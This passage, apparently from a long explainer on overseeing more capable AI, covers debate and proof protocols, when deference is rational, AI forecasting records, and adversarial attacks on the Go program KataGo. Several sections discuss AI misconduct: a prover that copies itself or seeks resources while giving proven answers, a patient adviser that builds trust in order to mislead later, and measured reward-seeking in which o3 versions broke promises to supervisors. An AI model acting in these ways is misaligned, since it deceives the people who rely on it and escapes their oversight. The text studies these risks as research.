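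*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), also by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, changes Bob's task. Alice still divides the argument into smaller claims, but Bob gives each one a probability instead of picking out the false one. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

Suppose Alice makes 1,000 claims and Bob knows that exactly one is false, but not which one. In an ordinary debate, Bob would have one chance in 1,000 of naming it. Now Bob can give each claim a probability of 99.9% and still hold that the whole argument fails. If Alice doesn't know where the flaw is either, she can't offer a better estimate for any claim, so Bob's ignorance no longer helps her win.

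This causes a problem when Alice is right. If all 1,000 claims are true but Bob gives each a probability of 99.9% and treats them as independent, the whole argument has a probability of only 37%. An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to be able to win only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. Without stability, an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument, but people may not get some correct answers.

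### Questioning one system without an honest opponent

Debate still requires one of the two systems to be honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that people may not have an honest system to rely on, and that the two systems may not be equally capable. They return to proofs with a single prover, but now include human judgments.

No such method can work for every computation. Suppose an answer depends on a million human judgments, and changing any one of them would change the answer. A verifier that checks only a few hundred would almost certainly miss a single false one. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, in which the answer stays the same even if a small share of the judgments are wrong. This requirement is reasonable because people make mistakes, so an answer that depends on every judgment being right would be of little use.

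If an answer can withstand errors in up to 10% of the judgments, a prover has to falsify more than 10% of them to pass off a false answer. A verifier that checks 50 at random has about a 0.5% chance of missing every false one. The verifier also has to make sure that the prover commits to every judgment before learning which ones will be checked.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier can question a program running on the verifier's own computer. The verifier saves a copy of the program's state once the program has settled on its answers, asks a question, and restores the copy before asking the next one. The program has no memory of the earlier question, so it can't adapt its later answers to it. Police interview suspects in separate rooms for a similar reason. The program can still adapt its answers if it can leave itself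 notes somewhere the verifier doesn't reset, as many AI agents that use files and websites can.

Guan and colleagues tested the method on majority votes about handwritten digits. In place of a human judge, they used a small image classifier that takes only six pixels at a time as input. For the largest votes, with about 67 million partial views of an image, the verifier typically used the classifier's answers only 80 times. Verification took about an eighth as long as counting the votes directly, and the chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

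The prover took almost 60 times as long as a direct count. In the experiment, the program looked up each judgment in a table, and the overhead would matter less if judgments took more work to produce. Guan and colleagues also admit that their test didn't need a prover, since anyone can estimate the result of a vote by sampling about 80 ballots. The method would be more useful for computations in which earlier judgments determine later questions, but they haven't tested it on any.

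Proof systems already in use, for example in blockchains, usually rely on cryptography, so they are sound only if the prover can't solve certain mathematical problems. That is a risky assumption about a prover more capable than oneself. Guan and colleagues point to AI-written papers from October 2026 arguing that the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some search problems are, is false. If those papers are right, there is also a faster attack on a problem that much of today's encryption relies on being hard. Guan and colleagues' own method, like sumcheck, is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but one of the faster methods in *How to Avoid Debate* relies on cryptography, so it isn't.

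### Models that prove their answers

Developers can also train a model to supply proofs along with its answers. Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum call such systems *self-proving models*. Suppose someone asks one for the greatest common divisor of 72 and 30. It could answer 6 and add that 6 = 5 × 30 − 2 × 72. The verifier checks that 6 divides both numbers. It also checks the equation, which shows that any common divisor of 72 and 30 must divide 6, so none can be greater than 6. Neither check depends on how the model found the answer.

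*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that, for these models, soundness must hold for every question and every prover, but how often the model convinces the verifier is measured only over typical questions. Training may therefore produce a model that often fails to prove its answers, but it can't make the verifier less sound.

This protection depends on the verifier following its instructions exactly. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, point out that self-proving models need a hand-designed verifier, so they are limited to problems for which people know how to design one. Developers could use a language model as the verifier for other problems, but they would lose the guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) notes that such a verifier may reject sound arguments or accept flawed ones when a subject is near the limit of its competence. Human verifiers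 also make mistakes and get tired.

Even a perfect verifier can only check a claim that someone has stated exactly. "This network gives this output for this input" is nearly such a claim, but neural networks round numbers as they calculate, and sumcheck requires exact arithmetic. In *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations*, Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues extend the protocol to allow for small errors. A proof of this kind could show that a company ran the model it said it ran, but not that the model's advice was good.

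A proof also covers only one answer. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checkers*, which run a program on related problems to find out whether its answer to one problem is right. According to the textbook chapter, a program can pass this check and still give wrong answers to other problems. This limitation is manageable for answers, because people can ask for a new proof each time and ignore any answer the program can't prove.

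Soundness limits the false statements a prover can get accepted, but it does not limit the prover's actions or goals. Suppose an AI system that runs a water network proves that its pumping schedule is the cheapest one that keeps every tank at a safe level. The schedule may still dry out a wetland that nobody mentioned in the requirements. The proof would also be valid if the system had copied itself to another computer while working on the schedule. A system seeking more resources for its own goals would even have a reason to give correct, proven answers, since people would then let it run more of the network.

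People could try to limit the prover's influence on the world to its messages by running it on an isolated machine, and act only on what it has proved. Vinge imagined a fast-thinking prisoner whose "helpful advice" would incidentally set it free. If its masters ignored any advice that came without a proof, they would be much harder to trick, but they would also have to give up most of the advice they wanted, because few useful recommendations are exact enough to prove.

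## When deferring to a more capable adviser is rational

Most useful advice comes without a proof. A patient who follows a doctor's advice without understanding the reasoning expects the doctor's judgment to be more accurate than the patient's own. *Deference* means adopting another agent's judgment in place of one's own for this reason. Philosophers have studied when deference is rational, including cases where the adviser is one's future self.

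### A better-informed later self

Bas van Fraassen proposed the *reflection principle* in 1984. Schwarz, in *Desire Reflection*, writes it as

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

where P₁(A) is the probability someone gives to A now, P₂(A) is the probability they will give it later, and the bar means "on the assumption that". Suppose a patient is waiting for a test result. On the assumption that she will think an infection 70% likely tomorrow, she should think it 70% likely today. If she expects to end up at either 70% or 10%, with equal chances, she should now be at 40%, the average of the two. She can trust her later opinion in this way without knowing what it will be.

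Spohn (2023) notes that the principle holds only under restrictions. Schwarz gives the example of someone who knows that a blow to the head will make them believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat. They shouldn't believe it today. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgment.

Someone who expects the blow to the head would pay 99p today for a ticket worth £1 if the Earth is round, then sell it for 1p tomorrow, for a guaranteed loss of 98p. Philosophers often take such a loss as a sign that a person's beliefs contradict one another, but Briggs argues that some of these losses reveal only self-doubt. In this case, the person's current beliefs are consistent, and the problem is how they expect those beliefs to change. Briggs adds that someone nearly certain to update properly on new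 evidence should come close to obeying the principle.

A related theorem explains why a better-informed opinion is worth waiting for. I. J. Good argued in 1967 that someone who will use information properly never expects to lose by looking at it before deciding, as long as it is free:

E[maxₐ E(U(a) | I)] ≥ maxₐ E[U(a)]

U(a) is the value of taking action a, and I is the information. The person on the left sees the information before picking the best action, while the person on the right has to pick one action without it.

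Suppose a farmer can harvest today, which is worth 0, or wait a week. Waiting gains 4 if the weather stays dry and loses 10 if there is a storm. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a storm, so waiting is worth −0.2 on average and she would harvest today. But a free forecast is due this evening. She thinks there is a 0.4 probability that it will put the chance of a storm at 60% and a 0.6 probability that it will put it at 10%, and she would believe either figure. At 60% she would still harvest. At 10% she would wait, which would then be worth 2.6 on average. Reading the forecast first is therefore worth 0.6 × 2.6, or 1.56, on average.

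The farmer reads the forecast and decides for herself. She could do equally well by letting the forecaster decide, provided she would adopt the forecaster's probabilities and the forecaster chose according to the farmer's gains and losses.

### Advisers unsure of their own reliability

Haim Gaifman, Adam Elga and other philosophers have studied principles of the same form for experts:

π(A | P(A) = x) = x

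Here π stands for one's own probabilities and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) explains why this requirement is too strict when the expert is *modest*, meaning not certain that it is the expert. Such doubt is often reasonable, and agents that reason by proof face a version of it because they cannot prove that all their own proofs are reliable.

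Suppose a pumping station has one faulty valve, and the manager thinks the north and south valves are equally likely to be the faulty one. Head office has two engineers. Anna is 90% sure that the north valve is faulty, and Ben is 80% sure that the south valve is. The manager and both engineers know that the better engineer is right about the valve, but only head office knows which engineer is better. Anna is therefore 90% sure that she is the better engineer, and Ben is 80% sure that he is.

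The manager asks head office to send the better engineer, and neither engineer knows about the request. If Anna arrives, the manager learns that Anna is the better engineer and can be certain that the north valve is faulty. Anna doesn't know she is the better engineer, so she is only 90% sure. Under the reflection principle, the manager should also be only 90% sure. A principle that requires this exact match rules out deferring to Anna, although letting her choose the valve is plainly a good idea.

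Elga and others therefore defended a revised principle, *New Reflection*, under which people should adopt the opinion the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Learning this would make Anna certain of the north valve, as the manager is. But New Reflection is too weak. Suppose instead that the better engineer is always 80% sure of the wrong valve. Telling her that she is the better engineer would change her mind, and she would then agree with the manager, as New Reflection requires. If nobody tells her, she will repair the wrong valve every time.

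Dorst and colleagues propose that people defer to an expert when they would rather let the expert's opinions settle any decision than settle it themselves. They call this condition *Value*:

E(S) ≥ E(O), for every set of options and every option O in it

S is the plan of choosing whichever option is best according to the expert's probabilities, and E is the average result according to one's own probabilities. If repairing the right valve gains 1 and repairing the wrong one loses 1, the manager expects 0 from choosing by herself, 1 from deferring to the expert who favours the right valve, and −1 from deferring to the one who favours the wrong valve.

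They prove that Value is equivalent to a condition on opinions called *Total Trust*:

E[X | the expert's estimate of X is at least t] ≥ t, for every quantity X and every number t

Assuming the expert's estimate is high, one's own should be at least as high. When the expert is at least 90% sure that the north valve is faulty, the manager is 100% sure, which satisfies the condition. Information that Anna lacks can move the manager further in her direction without violating the condition. The expert who favours the wrong valve fails, because when she is at least 80% sure that the north valve is faulty, the manager knows it is fine.

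The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probability of every statement. Dorst and colleagues give an example with three possible situations, to which a person assigns probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. The person trusts the expert's probabilities, including conditional ones, for every statement. A bet pays 29 in the first situation and loses 3 in the second and 13 in the third, so by the person's own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. Yet the expert would expect a gain and take the bet, whichever opinions the expert holds. The person knows this beforehand and would rather not let the expert decide.

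People usually defer to an adviser only on some questions. They ask a forecaster about tomorrow's weather, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. On a single question, an adviser can deserve Total Trust even when some of the adviser's figures are wrong. Suppose a forecaster is certain of rain on a quarter of days and certain of dry weather on another quarter, and is always right on those days. On the remaining days she says 60%, but it rains on only half of them. Someone who hears "60%" should put the chance of rain at 50%, but someone who has to choose between her judgment and their own before hearing the forecast should still choose hers.

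### An adviser that may aim to mislead

Dorst and colleagues compare deference to giving someone power of attorney. In their theory, the expert supplies only opinions, and the options are judged by the values of the person who defers. But a real attorney can use superior knowledge to serve someone else.

Suppose accepting right advice gains 1, accepting wrong advice loses 10 and declining gives 0. An honest adviser who is right 99% of the time is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89 for each piece of advice accepted. An equally capable adviser who aims to mislead, and is therefore wrong 99% of the time, is worth 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 10 = −9.89. If m is the probability that the adviser aims to mislead, accepting is better than declining only when

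0.89(1 − m) − 9.89m > 0

which means that m must be below about 8.3%.

Making the adviser more capable hardly changes this limit. Even for a perfect adviser, which would always be right if honest and always wrong if it aimed to mislead, the limit would be 1/11, or about 9.1%. If there is a 10% chance that the adviser aims to mislead, its advice is not worth accepting on these terms, however capable it is. Capability matters more when the adviser is less capable, since one that is right only 90% of the time when honest is not worth following even if m is zero.

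Greater capability also doesn't make m smaller. Learning more about medicine makes an adviser better at both curing and poisoning people, and which it does depends on its goals. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) distinguish *performance trust*, which concerns whether a system works well, from *moral trust*, which concerns whether its apparent intentions are good. They note that a system can be highly capable but deceptive.

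A track record can lower m, but only if a misleading adviser would probably have produced a different one. An honest adviser that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of being right about 100 small matters in a row. An adviser that always tries to mislead has practically no chance, so such a record rules it out. But an adviser that gives good advice on small matters in order to mislead people later about a large one would have the same 37% chance as the honest adviser. If the honest adviser and this patient one were the only possibilities, and the patient one had a probability of 10% beforehand, its probability would still be 10% after a thousand right answers.

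### What a forecasting record covers

AI forecasters now have the kind of record that could justify performance trust. Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs tournaments in which AI programs ("bots") and professional human forecasters assign probabilities to the same future events. In spring 2026, it chose the ten best of 173 bots by their results on one set of questions, then compared them on 99 other questions with ten professionals it had chosen for their past accuracy and clear explanations. It hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots could not copy them.

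This tests deference by record quite directly, because Metaculus picked the bots for past accuracy and then scored them on new questions. For a question whose answer turns out to be yes, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

so zero is a tie and a negative score favours the professionals. A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual result about 18% less probability than the professionals did.

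| Period | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Human professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten. The result also applies only to selected bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, so being an AI is not a reason to defer to a forecaster that lacks a good record of its own.

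The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes similar progress on a benchmark that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, disputes the conclusion in *Not So Fast*. It cites the professionals' large lead at Metaculus, which is out of date, but it makes a good objection that Metaculus asks only short-term questions. The spring questions all had answers by the end of May, so they are weak evidence of how well a bot can judge whether a dam will last fifty years.

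Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, asks how far forecasting bots' success carries over to other kinds of question, including conditional ones such as how likely a stock market crash would be if the Democrats won the next election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers told Alexander that the systems were probably still behind the top superforecasters.

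Forecasters are also weak at predicting AI progress. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, and AI solved one. One miss proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Alexander's stronger evidence is that forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. This weakness matters to anyone who wants an AI adviser's opinion about more capable AI systems.

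Some advice can never be scored because it compares two futures, and only one of them will happen. An answer to whether electing the Democrats would harm the economy is one example. The Forecasting Research Institute has found a partial substitute in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change only one thing and see what difference it makes. This lets them score answers about causes, though only in a world much simpler than the real one.

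### Aims that good behaviour does not reveal

An adviser's record may be consistent with several aims, even if it is long and covers the right kind of question. For example, developers often train language models by having an automated *grader* score their answers. A model may learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, both kinds of model behave identically and score equally well.

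To test whether a model follows its developers or its grader, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of it different beliefs by training them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and other documents. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The second copy should break the promise more often than the first if the model follows its developers, and less often if it follows the grader.

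They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended far more on what it thought would earn a reward.

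Telling a model what the grader wants would be a poor test, because the model may recognise the test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. Changing only its beliefs about the grader doesn't work either. In an early trial, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders and gave it documents in which European law favoured a certain coding style. The model adopted the style, reasoning that the leaders must endorse the law. Having two authorities disagree removes this ambiguity. To check the method, they tried it on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority each time.

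The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, and the size of the trend varied between tests. As a side effect of the documents, both copies of the early version broke the promise less often than it had before the extra training, probably because so much text about honesty had made honesty more prominent.

A reward-seeking model falls between the two advisers in the calculation, the honest one and the one that always misleads. It gives right answers where it expects a grader to reward them, but its aims may lead it to answer differently elsewhere. A record made up entirely of scored questions is therefore especially weak evidence about its advice on questions that nobody will score. More scored questions would not help, but an experiment in which seeking reward and advising honestly lead to different behaviour would. Such an experiment requires access to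 the model's training, which developers have and most people who take its advice do not.

### Whether an AI system can be an authority

An *epistemic authority* is a source whose word is reason enough to believe something. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that people must rely on such sources, because nobody has the time or ability to master every subject. A person can have good reason to believe an expert without knowing the expert's reasons or being able to follow them.

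Hardwig's view raises the question of whether to weigh an authority's word against other considerations or let it replace one's own judgment. Suppose an adviser answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 95 right. A user who can't tell which five are wrong overrules the adviser on ten. Even if those ten happen to include all five mistakes, the user corrects five answers and spoils five. Overruling the adviser improves the total only if more than half of the overruled answers were wrong. Some mistakes are easy to spot, such as a recommended dose a thousand times larger than the one on the packet, so even a very reliable adviser's word should be open to question.

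Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems can have this kind of authority. Everett and colleagues describe a standard view on which trust depends on the other party's goodwill or response to obligations. Its defenders think people can rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, but cannot trust it, and one of them calls trust in AI "conceptual nonsense". Others, as recently as 2025, deny that AI systems have justified beliefs or intend to communicate as people do. If they are right, an AI system cannot vouch for a claim as Hardwig's experts can.

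Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, reply that a system's answers can be justified even if it understands nothing, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. This is reasonable, since people learn the temperature from thermometers, which have no beliefs. But a thermometer also has no aims, and it works the same way whether or not anyone will check the reading. Reliability on past questions is not enough for an adviser that might behave differently when nobody is checking. Beyond competence, Marchal and colleagues accordingly want a system's claims to be open to refutation and its conduct to show intellectual virtues.

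The critics' concern about goodwill therefore matters in practice, whether or not "trust" is the right word. A patient whose illness is new to medicine has no record of past treatment to consult, and relies partly on the doctor wanting to help. With an AI system, people need some other evidence of what it is trying to do.

In practice, how much people defer to an adviser may not depend on how much they say they trust it. Everett and colleagues describe a study across several cultures in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their own judgments about equally after hearing from either.

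## Human experts and superhuman game engines

Chess players have had machines of world-champion strength since the late 1990s, and Go players since 2016. No other experts have as much experience with agents better than themselves. These players are poor at predicting such an agent's moves, but they are much better at understanding the moves afterwards and can learn from them. It is less clear whether they can safely rely on such agents.

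### Unexpected moves

Deep Blue and Kasparov played six games in May 1997. Kasparov won the first, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, the second game astonished him and other grandmasters because the computer built up a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. He accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly twenty years.

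Kasparov resigned that game, and analysts soon found a line that seemed to save it. He seems to have assumed that a program playing so well could not have left him a draw. He may also have read too much into a strange rook move that Deep Blue made near the end of the first game. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, later said that because of a programming error, the program had failed to settle on a move and fell back on a random one. The move was therefore no more a sign of hidden strength than one of RandomBlue's would be, but Kasparov couldn't tell this from the board.

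AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016. Its most famous move was the 37th of the second game, a stone placed further from the edge than players normally thought wise so early in a game. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it. One of the English-language commentators, a professional of the highest rank, called the move very strange, and the other thought it was a mistake, but people now cite it as a brilliant new idea.

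The estimate measures how unusual the move was, not how good. A Go board has 361 points, so AlphaGo had over 300 legal moves, and people almost never play most of them because they are bad. The commentators had good reason to doubt the move until they saw its effect later in the game.

Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own. His 78th move was a wedge between AlphaGo's stones in the centre, and AlphaGo, although the stronger player, had rated this move, too, as extremely unlikely. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, reported that AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% a move later, and that the estimate collapsed only around move 87.

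Such moves are famous because they are rare, so a broader comparison is a better measure of how often experts and engines agree. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compares professional Go players' moves with the choices of KataGo, a superhuman program. About 40% were the same. The professionals were choosing their own moves, so they might match KataGo more often if they were trying to predict its choices.

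### Judging a move after seeing it

Experts can often see the point of a move they would not have found. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, using ideas taken from inside DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It chooses moves by searching ahead with a neural network, which represents each position as a long list of numbers.

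Schut and colleagues compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a given position with several lines it rejected. They searched the network's internal activations for a simple pattern that was stronger at every step of the preferred line than in the rejected ones, and called such a pattern a concept. They kept only concepts that seemed to be missing from human games and that helped another AI system improve when it studied examples. They then turned each concept into chess puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

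In one puzzle, most players would keep attacking the enemy king by capturing a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. This relieves the pressure on the king and gives the opponent time, but it is the only plan that keeps the advantage.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to them, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues' 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, gives the scores as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

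| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

Before studying, some of the best players in the world found AlphaZero's move only a quarter of the time. Schut and colleagues had picked the positions for their novelty, so this result is weak evidence of how often the players would find its move in ordinary positions.

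The grandmasters' comments show more clearly what they had understood. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn push, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the cover around Black's king, so White could later give up the queen and come out ahead. Without the pawn move, White would lose in the same line. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move clever and explained why it worked.

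The improvement from 13 to 24 is encouraging but far from conclusive. The study had no control group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have just learned to distrust the natural move. The fourth grandmaster solved only one more puzzle than before. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected it in a later one because the opponent could hold on to extra material. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose something else. Schut and colleagues suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies even after learning the concept.

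People can also know that a move is right without seeing why. Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with six pieces or fewer, and Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, note that such play can look weird to people. These moves are known to be correct because the computer has followed every line to the end, but a player who memorised one might not know what to do in a slightly different position.

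An engine's evaluation can be correct but of little use to a human player. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that the evaluation often depends on a precise sequence of best moves that most players couldn't find. If an engine rates a position as winning because of one exact ten-move sequence, a club player who aims for that position may well lose. An evaluation of how the game is likely to go between people would be more useful to that player.

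Experts cannot tell how far even the strongest engine is from perfect play. In 2017 a later version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. Ke said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, a new program, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version of AlphaGo by 89 games to 11.

### Learning from the engines

Shin and colleagues studied whether professional Go players improved once they had superhuman programs to learn from. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each decision, the Go program KataGo simulated 10,000 patterns of play. Shin and colleagues scored each move by comparing the player's chance of winning after it with the chance after KataGo's best move.

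The quality of human play had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified each game's novel move, the first move that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in their collection. After 2016, novel moves came earlier, even though they should come later as the collection grows, because players have already tried more sequences.

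Novel moves used to score 0.61 points lower than familiar ones on the quality index. Afterwards the difference was only 0.09 points, because familiar moves had improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11. These figures are adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game.

Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They excluded the 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice and found that the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would no longer help.

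A comparison of play before and after 2016 can't prove that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The review also cites research that dates the improvement to early 2017, when a strong engine became freely available, and finds that younger players gained much more than older ones.

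Another limitation is that KataGo produced the scores, and players were learning from programs of the same kind. A player who copied KataGo's general style would score well even where that style was mistaken. This probably matters little in the opening, but the study measures agreement with KataGo's evaluations better than it measures progress towards perfect play.

Amateurs may benefit less. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) looked at 3,000 players on the chess site Lichess who had played at least one game against a program. Those who used AI to review more of their losses against programs later played slightly more accurately against people, but the effect was clearly above zero only in an analysis that also counted the wins they reviewed. Reviewing wins made no detectable difference. Players choose whether to review a game, so the small gain may be only because keener players both review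 more and improve faster.

Learning has not brought human players close to the strength of the best go programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* puts the best human ratings below 3,900 and AlphaGo Zero's at 5,185. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs, because a person would lose almost every game and the results would not be a useful measure of its strength.

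### Human and engine together

For some years, a person and an engine together played better than either did alone. In 1998 Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León, Spain, in which both could consult a computer, a format Kasparov called advanced chess. The match ended 3–3, whereas a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. The computers checked both players' tactics, so Kasparov lost much of his usual advantage in calculation.

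In 2005 an online chess tournament let teams use any mixture of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The winners were good at deciding which positions to investigate and what to do when their programs disagreed. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good method for using machines could beat strong players with a poor one.

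Human partners were useful when chess engines calculated superbly but often misjudged long-term plans. Later engines misjudged them less often. In 2017, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, which was already far stronger than any person, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. A person who overrules such a program in an ordinary position now usually chooses a worse move. Correspondence chess players may consult engines for days over each move, and almost all their top-level games end in draws, so any human contribution rarely shows in the results.

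People may still have something to add when the opponent is human. Miller and colleagues imagine a program that always plays a theoretically best move. In a drawn position, it might pick a line that any grandmaster could hold, because in theory all drawing moves are equal. A good human player would pick the line in which the opponent is most likely to go wrong. Miller and colleagues guess that a perfect program might beat a world-class player about 99% of the time, though they say the true figure could be 90% or 99.9%. They think the program would need to understand human psychology to do better.

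A person can also help by knowing when not to trust the engine, but this is difficult if the engine doesn't indicate when its evaluation is uncertain. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, argues that a system that gives strong advice but cannot identify when its analysis is unreliable may be less useful than one with well-calibrated confidence. KataGo is one example.

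### How a weak strategy beats KataGo

The programs that Wang and colleagues trained to beat KataGo lose to human amateurs. The team first trained an attacker that led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo searched ahead little or not at all, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. The team then trained a new attacker against KataGo with this rule added, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

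The new attacker lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. A human player would see the danger in time. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often revises that estimate only one move before the capture.

KataGo loses to the attacker less often when it searches further ahead, but it still loses most games. When it examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any person, the attacker won 97% of games. When it examined ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker won 72%.

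Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games. Playing without a computer, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. A human professional with that head start would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several top programs.

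These results do not fit on any rating scale. The attacker wins 97% of its games against KataGo, which should put it about 600 points above a program already rated far above every human, yet it loses to amateurs. Ratings are reliable only when a player who does well against one opponent does correspondingly well against others. This holds for ordinary players because they try to play well in general, but not for an attacker trained only to exploit one program.

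### Attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined whether KataGo's weakness could be removed once people knew about it. KataGo's developer had begun adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the new versions soon defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against these versions and also tried two defences of their own. In the first, an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker, for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the original design.

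| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence made attacks harder or made them require more computation, but none stopped them. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with different shapes or different stones inside it. People find all of these variations about equally easy to deal with, so the defended programs had apparently learned particular shapes and not the general idea that a ring can be captured. One attacker learned a quite different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the rules then forbid it to recapture. This attacker won 91% of games against a version from late 2023, though it did worse when that version searched further.

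The vision transformer also lost, although it combines information from the whole board more directly than KataGo's original type of network, which works up from small patches. This is evidence against the common explanation that KataGo might have trouble with large rings because it builds up from small patches. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that only plays itself may never meet a strategy it has no reason to use.

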